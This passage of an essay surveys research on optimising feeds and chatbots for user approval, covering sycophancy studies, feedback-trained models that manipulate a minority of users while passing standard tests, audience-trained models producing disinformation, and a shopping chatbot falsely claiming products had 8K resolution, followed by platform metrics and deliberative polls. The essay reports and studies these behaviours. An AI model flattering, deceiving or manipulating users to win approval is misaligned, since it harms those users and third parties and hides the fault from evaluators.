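That makes the fault hard to find, since an average over all users would look almost perfect. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback does not represent real users in general. The experiment therefore does not measure how often this happens in a real product, where developers also use other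 reward signals. However, the mechanism needs only a few users who reward harmful answers.

In those settings, the person giving the thumbs-up is usually also the one who gets hurt. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over an audience, which can also harm the public. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each wrote pairs of sales pitches for products, election statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated readers chose between the two messages in each pair, and training reinforced the more popular one. Another model checked the messages for falsehoods, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. The rate of harmful content rose after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

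The largest increase in disinformation was in Qwen's social media posts, where the rate rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. These posts beat those of the untrained model in 57.5% of contests. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. El and Zou's examples of disinformation include a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the source article said at least 78.

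The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods, and the method with the 6.3% gain raised deception by only 5.7%. The election figures also combine results from two different models. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive (from 0.91% to 1.43%) but won hardly any more contests, so it is hard to call this a trade-off. When El and Zou showed real people 925 pairs of Llama's pitches, however, participants preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time, so at least some of the gain in approval was not an artefact of the simulation. Optimising for an audience seems to make false and inflammatory messages more likely in these models, though how much more likely varies greatly with the task.

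### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

Commercial chatbots learn from a mixture of signals, so the training experiments cannot show how sycophantic they are. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the sycophancy of eleven models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They calculated the share of each model's replies that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that took a clear position.

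Some of their prompts were ordinary requests for advice. Others were 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. A third set described harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work, and the models endorsed 47% of these.

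Cheng and colleagues summarize this as AI affirming users' actions 49% more often than people did. That seems to mean 49 percentage points, not a relative increase. The figures for the three sets are 48, 51 and 47, which average about 49, and the human rate for the Reddit posts was 0%, so a relative increase can't be calculated for that set. If this reading is right, the models endorsed the user in about 87% of ordinary advice cases, compared with 39% for people. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero partly because of how the researchers chose them, so the advice requests allow a fairer comparison.

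The flattery is often easy to miss. Stanford University (2026) explains that the models rarely told users they were "right" and tended to use neutral, academic language. One user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship beyond money.

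Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

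| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Neither a cooler tone nor being told that an AI had written the reply reduced the effect on their judgement.

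These experiments compare a chatbot that takes the user's side with one that takes the other side. There was no neutral version, because readers tended to interpret "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. In the live chat, which is closest to how people use these products, the effect on willingness to repair was only a third as large as in the first experiment. Participants answered right after a single exchange, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

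An experiment by Hall and Hart in *Computers in Human Behavior* helps with the missing comparison because it included a popular chatbot with its normal settings. According to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean-language article (Lee, 2026), 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots: one that validated their views, one that challenged them, or the standard product. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer messages, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more.

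The standard chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on attraction, enjoyment and depth of thought. That fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that ordinary models tend to side with the user. But Hall and Hart's participants had only one conversation, on one kind of topic, and their feeling that they had learned something is weak evidence that they did.

### A friend or a neutral adviser?

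Whether a chatbot agrees too much depends on whom you compare it with. In a July 2026 letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University called sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of rewards based on what users prefer. In passages quoted by Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng objected that highly rated Reddit comments may be a poor guide to how people behave face to face, where they flatter each other too. He added that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and discourage people from using it.

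In their reply in the same journal, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use one chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because users often see AI as external and objective. They got similar results when paid online workers judged the disputes instead of Reddit's members. They say it is still an open question whether close friends would have been as indulgent as the chatbots.

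The researchers have the stronger argument about advice. Someone who asks a friend for support usually knows that the friend is biased, so the bias does less harm. But participants in the experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment those who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected. Meng's point about empathy is harder to dismiss, since people sometimes want comfort rather than a verdict. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained again when a later version of the chatbot seemed cold.

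### The person who is not in the conversation

The sycophantic replies in these experiments were less likely to mention the point of view of the other person, such as the girlfriend who believed for two years that her partner was unemployed, or the neighbour the resident is writing about. That person may have the most to lose from the advice, but never sees it and so cannot rate it.

In this respect a chatbot can be worse than a feed. If the resident posts her angry reply on the forum, the neighbour can answer or report it, and the software records his response. If she polishes the reply with a chatbot first, only she can rate the chatbot's help. The Next Web (2026) reports that a writer in Texas discovered her boyfriend had been complaining about their relationship to ChatGPT and had written that he was not proud of her. Any rating he gave ChatGPT's answers could not have included her view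 of them.

The harm is an externality, like the harm from the posts mocking the next street, but here residents take turns causing it and suffering it. Suppose reassurance benefits the person who gets it by 1 and harms the other party by 1.5, because an apology never comes. Someone who is on each side equally often then loses a net 0.5 for every two disputes, even if every thumbs-up was honest.

Lee cites a Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the previous month. About 44% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of those said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The survey doesn't show that the advice was sycophantic or the decisions bad, but decisions like these usually affect other people too.

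### What developers have promised

In January 2026, Anthropic published a long statement of the values it wants its chatbot Claude to have. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to look past what users want at the moment to their "long-term flourishing", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness*. This is close to the distinction between immediate satisfaction and long-term individual benefit, but the line concerns the user and does not settle what Claude owes other people.

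OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024 and has since revised substantially, according to the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The February 2025 version said the assistant shouldn't agree to everything "like a sycophant" and could politely push back when a request went against the user's best interests.

OpenAI published that sentence two months before it released the sycophantic update. The rule was clear enough, but no test in the launch process checked whether the model followed it, while several measures tracked whether users were pleased. A written commitment affects a chatbot only through the training and testing that put it into practice. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* raises a similar worry about Anthropic's document, noting that language models still tend to affirm users and can repeatedly approve of their views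 in long conversations.

### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Companies have replaced GPT-4o and the other models of its generation, so the figures from Cheng and colleagues may not describe the chatbots people use at the end of 2026. Comparable scores for models released late in the year are hard to find, and the more recent tests measure narrower things.

Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports on a study in which users insisted on a falsehood, such as that a square has five sides. Across seven models, the share of replies that affirmed the repeated claim ranged from 0.08% to 12.3%. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same statement. The large gap between models suggests that developers have a good deal of control over this kind of agreement.

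Instructions can also help. De la Rosa and Madisetti of Georgia Tech, whose work Lee also describes, ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce a belief merely to please the user cut the number of affirming replies by 73.8%, and having the models also check their own answers raised the reduction to 77%. The researchers did not test this with real patients. A company that made such an instruction the default would be offering the kind of chatbot that Hall and Hart's participants liked less.

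Low scores on tests like these would not show that a chatbot gives fair advice about a quarrel. A model can refuse to say that a square has five sides and still tell the resident that her angry reply was understandable. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the statement but flatters the person. An average can also hide what Williams and colleagues found, that a chatbot can behave well with 98% of its users but not with the rest. A more convincing test would vary who is asking and have someone other than the user judge the reply.

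## Would better signals from individual users be enough?

There is a good case that feeds and chatbots need better measurement rather than a collective process. ChatGPT became sycophantic after OpenAI gave weight to thumbs-up ratings, and many Facebook users disliked their feeds after the company gave heavy weight to comments. Users could have reported much of what was wrong if the companies had asked better questions or waited longer for the answers. Better questions can also help when users disagree, since a personalised feed can give each of them something different without requiring them to agree. Companies may be willing to make these changes, because people who are glad they used a service have a reason to come back. Cunningham and colleagues consider surveys about individual posts and better quality scores the most promising near-term steps.

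Some defenders of this view would even keep retention as a guide. Jonathan Stray, one of Cunningham's co-authors, told Tech Policy Press that there is "a pretty good argument" that someone who returns over months or years benefits from the product. He is probably right about many users, though the students who stayed on TikTok for fear of missing out are a counterexample.

### From clicks to predicted answers

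YouTube has changed what it measures more than once, as it described in a 2021 blog post. In 2011 its staff learned that a click did not mean a viewer had found what she wanted. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on a video that seemed to offer them, find a person in a bedroom talking about the match, and try again with the same result. A system that learned from clicks would have counted each of those clicks as a success. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its recommendations, and views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube kept the change, and Cunningham and colleagues say the company reported higher retention in the long run.

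But people also stay up late watching videos they later regret, so YouTube began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. Few viewers answer these surveys, so a model predicts how everyone else would have answered.

YouTube had difficulty defining the new goal. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2019), it was working on a measure called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work. The definition mattered because YouTube uses such metrics to decide how to pay staff and design its recommendation software. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet issues, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being, despite what it says about satisfaction. YouTube and Mozilla could both be right, since a system can use predicted survey answers and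 still give more weight to watch time. Outsiders can't check because YouTube does not publish its weights.

### How long does a test need to run?

The best evidence that better measurement can make up for an initial loss of engagement comes from tests that ran longer than usual. In one, YouTube began demoting tabloid-style videos in 2015. This reduced watch time by 0.5% at first but had increased it after three months. YouTube's own post reports only a 0.5% gain over two and a half months. Both accounts can be right if an early loss turned into a gain.

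Facebook ran a similar test in reverse, giving a random group of users a feed with fewer quality signals. The largest effects came from dropping the signals that demoted clickbait and "ad farms", low-quality sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

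In both cases, showing people less junk would have benefited even a company that cared only about usage. But the tests don't prove that users were better off, since more watch time can also mean more regret. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the two-year decline at Facebook. Clickbait is also an easy case, because hardly anyone defends it after clicking. In *Better Feeds*, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) warn that ranking by quality may be hard to apply widely because people disagree about which values a feed should promote.

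YouTube already makes some of these contested judgements. In its post, the company acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but says it still doesn't want to recommend it. Human raters assess whether videos are misleading or harmful, and software extends their judgements to the rest of the site. YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019. In the United States, the time people spent watching recommended borderline videos then fell by 70%, counting only videos from channels they did not subscribe to.

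### What can a company learn by asking?

Surveys reach people who never comment, and they can distinguish liking a post from reacting to it. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper already used surveys about individual posts. Each user answers very few of these surveys, so platforms have to predict the other answers. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's real answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

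A correlation of 0.2 is weak but still useful. Suppose the predictions and answers both follow a bell curve. If the neighbourhood forum used such a model to choose between two posts, it would pick the one the resident would rate higher about 56% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Over thousands of posts, showing her only the tenth with the highest predictions would raise her average rating by about 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 if the predictions were perfect. People may also rate the same post differently on different days, which limits how accurately any model can predict their ratings.

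However, the models often use engagement to predict the answers. If the forum's software learns that residents who comment on a post tend to call it worthwhile, the parking quarrel may get a high predicted rating even if no one has called it worthwhile. The quality of the predictions also varies by topic, so a model that works for pictures of cats may do badly on politics.

Even so, predicting users' survey answers can improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predictions of whether users would say a political post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was correlated with long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

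The wording of a survey can change the result. Platforms have found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, most answers are fours and fives, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also try different questions until it gets the answers it wants. Former employees have said that Facebook chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. That may have been sensible, but it means staff had some idea of what they wanted users to say.

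Questions about the whole service come closer to measuring what people prefer on reflection, but changes to the ranking barely affect the answers. When Facebook compared people who received its 2018 ranking with a group who did not, the number reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher among those who received it. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Ranking changes usually shift such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which is too little for most companies to detect.

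### Measuring long-term user value

If each signal has a different weakness, it makes sense to combine them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) sets out how. The institute, which connects research with technology policy, wants feeds to serve people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". It considers users' own settings the most reliable evidence of what those are. Where users haven't chosen any settings, a platform could use the accounts they follow, then surveys, and then predictions based on other users' answers. It could also ask a small group of users to deliberate about what the feed should aim for. Outsiders would check the result by surveying how many people regret their time on the platform or feel they have lost control of it.

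Settings let users say exactly what they want, but few people change them. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of their users did, apart from choosing whom to follow. A Meta document from 2021 shows how much the default matters. Only 0.72% of users hid the number of likes on posts when they had to choose to do so, but 35% left it hidden when that was the default. The share who prefer not to see likes is presumably somewhere in between.

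A platform can still learn a lot from the few who use the controls. In 2022 Facebook used signals such as clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict which posts other people would dislike. Users then gave more favorable answers to several survey questions. The "worth your time" score, for example, rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10%. But people also report or block posts to hurt an opponent, so some platforms limit the weight of such signals.

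Moehring and colleagues, a group of experts convened by the institute, turned these ideas into proposals for law and product design. Platforms would publish their ranking weights, their measures of long-term value and the metrics they use to judge product teams. Users could choose between feeds, including at least one designed for long-term value, which would be the default for children. If a platform did not know enough about what benefits children in the long run, it would give them a non-personalised feed by default. Platforms would also have to withhold design changes from some users for at least 12 months, publish the results and let an independent auditor check them. For countries outside the United States, the group recommends long-term value as the default for everyone.

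These are proposals, though they draw on tests of individual parts. Long tests are still rare, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*. A platform may run thousands of short experiments in a year, but most platforms do not keep a comparison group for longer than a quarter. A small platform may not have enough users to set aside for one.

Some American legislators have taken up these ideas. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3454* (2026), which Senator Sue Rezin filed in February, would require that feeds using personal data maximise, by default, "one or more long-term user value metrics". In Alabama, a bill by Representative Ben Robbins would make platforms disclose their inputs and weights and honour users' stated preferences, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions*. The effect of a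 rule like the one in Illinois would depend on which metrics counted, because many platforms could say they already complied if retention were one of them.

### Rating advice after seeing the result

The dating app Hinge asks its users whether they met a match and how the date went. Most chatbot training relies on ratings given when the conversation ends, so the rater has to guess how the advice will turn out. A chatbot can therefore get a better rating by making the rater too optimistic about the advice.

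In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a way round this called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. A second model, the world model, predicts what would happen next, and the evaluator sees this outcome before judging the chatbot. The chatbot's message is not used to simulate the outcome, so giving false hope no longer helps the chatbot. The world model can be wrong about many things without rewarding the chatbot for misleading users.

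In the main experiments, small open models advised shoppers who could not see the products' features. A shopper might have to ask the chatbot which of three televisions had 8K resolution, for example. Another language model acted as shopper, world model and judge. When the chatbot learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, those ratings rose while the real value of the shoppers' decisions fell. One version trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The version that learned from hindsight said that none of the televisions had it.

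Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people. Participants made a purchase decision, rated the chatbot, found out whether the product met their needs and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the product. A decision scored −1 for a product that didn't meet the participant's needs, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable product, with the full 1 for the lowest price.

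| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared only the first row would have seen no reason to prefer the better chatbot. This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating can matter a lot. But the participants shopped for imaginary products with requirements the researchers had given them, and the "outcome" was a fact in a table. Advice about a career or a marriage rarely has such a clear result. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for longer chains of events. Hindsight training also improved the model's score on a standard test of sycophancy only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

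In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension to collect delayed ratings from everyday chatbot use. It prompts people to rate a conversation, then prompts them again when a related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer for 40 conversations, lowering it for 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on the chatbot's answer, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

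The fall in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and was the only significant result among five qualities, so it could be due to chance. More than two-thirds of the conversations were about homework, and nobody used the ratings to train a model. The study therefore shows that delayed ratings can be collected and suggests that people sometimes become more critical, but it doesn't show how often.

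Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) look much further ahead in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They use "alignment myopia" to mean a focus on immediate preferences that neglects later consequences. For example, a chatbot that does someone's thinking may please her every day while her own skills fade. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. A rating two days later would probably miss such a slow change. They argue for training that accounts for these effects, but do not test a method.

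### Helping people work out what they want

Waiting helps only if events give the user new information, and sometimes she needs to think instead. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that interviews people before it learns from them. They asked 21 students to judge whether a software character was behaving respectfully as it collected apples in a small grid, where each character owned an orchard. Each student commented on a few examples. A language model then guessed the student's criteria, suggested others the student might have overlooked, and asked about the case it was least sure of. Finally, another language model was given the whole conversation and used as a personal reward model, to judge new cases as that student would.

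The system matched the students' own judgements 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. Guessing would score 50%. Among nine students who judged dilemmas involving self-driving cars, the figures were 65% and 53%. But in the second study, a simple neural network given 30 of a student's decisions scored 79%. The dialogue seems most useful when a person can give only a few examples and has not yet settled on her criteria.

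The students also disagreed about respect. They used 12 criteria between them, and only two students used exactly the same set. When Blair and colleagues trained a single network on everybody's labels, it did no better than chance. Separate reward models would suit the 21 students if each had a personal assistant, but if they had to share one orchard, somebody would still need to choose between their definitions of respect.

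### Which version of the user should count?

Many of these methods put what people say, at the time or later, ahead of what they do. Critics can call this paternalistic. A viewer gives up an hour to watch celebrity gossip, but gives up nothing by telling a survey that it wasn't worth her time. She may enjoy gossip but feel she ought to prefer documentaries. A designer who believes the survey may be favouring the preference that matches the designer's own tastes.

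People choose differently from what they say they want. Dokoupil, Peska and Boratto (2023), in *Looks Can Be Deceiving*, asked 106 people to pick films from two lists in each of eight rounds. One list matched the person's predicted taste. The other also allowed for novelty and variety, in proportions that participants could set with sliders. They picked 37% of the films on the first list but only 19% or 26% on the second, depending on the method used to build it. Those who had asked for more variety than the median chose fewer films from the varied lists than those who had asked for less.

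On the other hand, participants who took a larger share of their early picks from the varied lists were happier with their recommendations later, rating them 2.92 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.61 for the rest. Variety may have been good for them even though it was less tempting, but nobody assigned them to choose varied films, so they may have been different to begin with. The eight rounds also followed one another without a break, and many participants seem to have misunderstood what the sliders measured. The study shows more clearly that what participants said differed from what they chose than which of the two to trust.

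Users' behaviour can also be a misleading sign of what they want. YouTube users told the Mozilla Foundation that they had watched "guilty pleasures", fallen for clickbait or clicked on videos by accident. They did not want similar videos, but a system that ranks by watch time would still recommend them.

The best reply to the charge of paternalism is that no signal is neutral. Choosing between watch time and a survey means choosing between what a viewer wants at midnight and what she wants when she stops to answer questions. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people have preferences at several levels, from passing urges to practical goals, a sense of who they are, and lasting values. They add that people partly form these preferences as they act on them, and even as they answer questions about them. In a well-known experiment, people were keener on a medical treatment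 when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, although the odds were the same. If preferences are partly formed in this way, a designer cannot simply give users what they already want. Meta, for example, had to choose some default for like counts, and either choice would have affected what people saw.

This answers the claim that following behaviour is the impartial option, but it doesn't let designers overrule people whenever they like. Acting on a viewer's own later judgement is different from replacing it with the company's. A feed that cuts down on gossip because she asked it to, and lets her change her mind, is hardly paternalistic. The objection of paternalism has more force when YouTube demotes flat-earth videos that she has said she likes. YouTube defends that decision partly by citing its responsibility to society, but the more it relies on this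 argument, the less the decision is about measuring what she wants.

### What would perfect measurement leave unsolved?

Suppose the chatbot and the forum could predict exactly what each resident would want after a year of experience and careful thought. The chatbot could still learn to polish angry replies to neighbours, if the senders were still glad a year later that they had sent them. A better simulation could also predict the neighbour's loss, but someone would have to decide how much that loss should count against the sender's gain.

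Other harms are spread across so many people that nobody would think to complain. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that AI can make people's ideas more alike, and the concern that people who get instant answers will contribute less to shared knowledge. Someone who asks a chatbot how to stop a cellar flooding, instead of asking on a forum, may be rightly satisfied with the answer, but the next household to search the forum won't find it there.

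Personalisation also stops working when people have to share a decision. Imagine the forum can pin only one notice to the top of the page for the whole street, about either parking or flood defences. Seventy households live uphill and thirty by the river. The table shows how much they value each choice on reflection, on a scale from 0 to 10 that we assume means the same to everyone.

| Pinned notice | Each uphill household | Each riverside household | Average |
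|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 5 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Flood defences | 3 | 9 | 4.8 |

A vote would choose parking by 70 to 30, while the highest average would choose flood defences, even though both use the same perfectly accurate information. Better measurement helps by showing how much the notice matters to the households by the river, which a vote count would hide. But it can't settle whether the street should go by the number of households or by how much each has at stake, and the two groups would benefit from different answers.

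## What does deliberation add, and does it improve judgement?

The pinned notice example treated each household's values as fixed, but deliberation might change them. An uphill resident who hears what last winter's flood did to her neighbours may care more about flood defences. Somebody may also suggest an option that no survey offered, such as pinning the flood notice in winter and the parking notice in summer.

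In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), the political theorist Jon Elster argued that it is fine to give consumers what they choose as long as the options differ only in how they affect the person choosing. A citizen's choice, he argued, also affects other people, who can reasonably object if her preference is spiteful or if she holds it only because everyone around her does. He therefore thought that adding up private preferences suits the market but not politics, which he called the forum, where people must defend their preferences in public. He thought much of his argument applied better to a firm or a local community than to a whole country.

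Private preferences can also mislead because people adjust what they want to what they think they can get. Riverside households that have asked for flood defences for ten years without success may say in a survey that they no longer care much about them. Their answers, even if recorded correctly, would be a poor guide to what the street should do.

Elster takes the alternative from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wanted public debate to change preferences. A car owner can hardly tell a meeting that the street should put parking first because it suits her, so she has to look for a reason others could accept. The theory also assumes that people who keep giving such reasons eventually come to believe them. Elster is sympathetic but points out that this is a claim about psychology, and that self-interest can persist even when people believe the reasons they give. For example, the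 car owner may sincerely come to believe that easier parking is the only way to save the local shops.

### Forming a goal before measuring it

A community may have no settled goal for a survey to find. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kidney transplants in the United States. In the early 2000s, the rules for allocating kidneys considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant was likely to add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it neglected medical urgency. Everybody wanted a fair system, but nobody could measure fairness until people had worked out how much each factor should count. After a 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

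People still need a way to combine their preferences after they deliberate. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, notes that political philosophers have stressed discussion while formal theorists have concentrated on combining individual opinions into a decision. A community needs both, because it will usually run out of time before everyone agrees. Konya and colleagues accept that even a complete record of what everyone wants after careful thought needs a rule to turn it into one decision, and they don't say which rule is right. If the residents of the street still disagreed after a weekend of discussion, they would again have to choose between a vote and an average.

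### How a mini-public works

A mini-public is a small group, chosen by lot to resemble a population, that deliberates on its behalf. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe a form called the deliberative poll, which goes as follows:

1. The organisers draw a random sample, balanced on traits such as age and region, and survey its members before they have read anything.
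2. A committee of people with opposing views checks the briefing material, which gives arguments for and against each option.
3. The participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and the organisers assign them at random to small groups. A trained moderator takes each group through the arguments on both sides without revealing a view.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
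5. The participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in private. Nobody asks for a show of hands, and the groups do not have to agree.

Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without taking part. A citizens' assembly works in much the same way, but meets over several weekends and ends with a joint recommendation. The one in British Columbia had about 160 members.

The small scale gives people a reason to make an effort. A voter among millions will almost never decide the outcome, so she gains little by studying the arguments, but her opinion might matter in a group of 13. The table compares a mini-public with other ways of finding out what people want.

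| | What people know when they answer | Time they spend | Whose answers count | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | What is on the screen | Seconds | Mostly those of heavy users | Almost nothing |
| Rating | The post or answer they have just read | Seconds or minutes | Those of people who bother to rate | Low |
| Referendum | Whatever they picked up during the campaign | As much as each voter likes | Those of everyone who votes, equally | High in total, low per voter |
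| Mini-public | Arguments from both sides, experts' answers and each other's experience | A weekend or more | Those of a few dozen to a few hundred people, on behalf of the rest | High per person |

James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist behind many deliberative polls, says that wide participation, equality and careful thought are hard to have at once, a problem he calls a trilemma. A referendum offers wide participation and equality, while a mini-public offers equality and careful thought, but only to a few people. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, note that even well-funded deliberative polls can include only a few hundred participants because of the cost of moderators, venues, sampling and pay.

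### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas at an event called America in One Room. In groups of about 13, they discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 stayed at home. Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. The table gives average support for five of them, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

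| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
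| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, but rarely by moving towards each other. In all five rows, both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap usually narrowed because one moved further. They moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 less divisive proposals.

People who had started at 0 or 10 also moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. Some of this was inevitable, since somebody at the end of a scale can only move inwards, but the change was significantly larger than in the control group on every proposal.

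Democrats' warmth towards Republicans also rose, by 13 degrees on the 100-degree thermometer, and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats rose by 14, while the control group hardly changed. The gap between how people felt about the two parties narrowed by 11 degrees among Democrats and 16 among Republicans. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, months of reordered feeds narrowed it by only about 1.5 degrees, but participants didn't have to give up a weekend.

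### Is a changed opinion a better one?

There is some evidence that arguments caused the changes. Democrats became less supportive of the $15 minimum wage after discussing how much living costs vary between regions, and of expensive programmes after discussing the national debt. In earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who received only the briefing material changed their minds little or not at all. Fishkin and colleagues also report that participants learned more facts, though people who know more facts may still weigh them badly.

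But there is no known correct answer to how many refugees a country should admit. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to somebody who sounds authoritative. The paper is about conversations with chatbots, but the same doubt applies to a weekend with moderators and experts. The Dallas results show that people's views changed under conditions that should favour good judgement, but not that their judgement improved.

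Most of the changes also faded. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again ten months later, during a bitter election campaign. They combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Participants' average score | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
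|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
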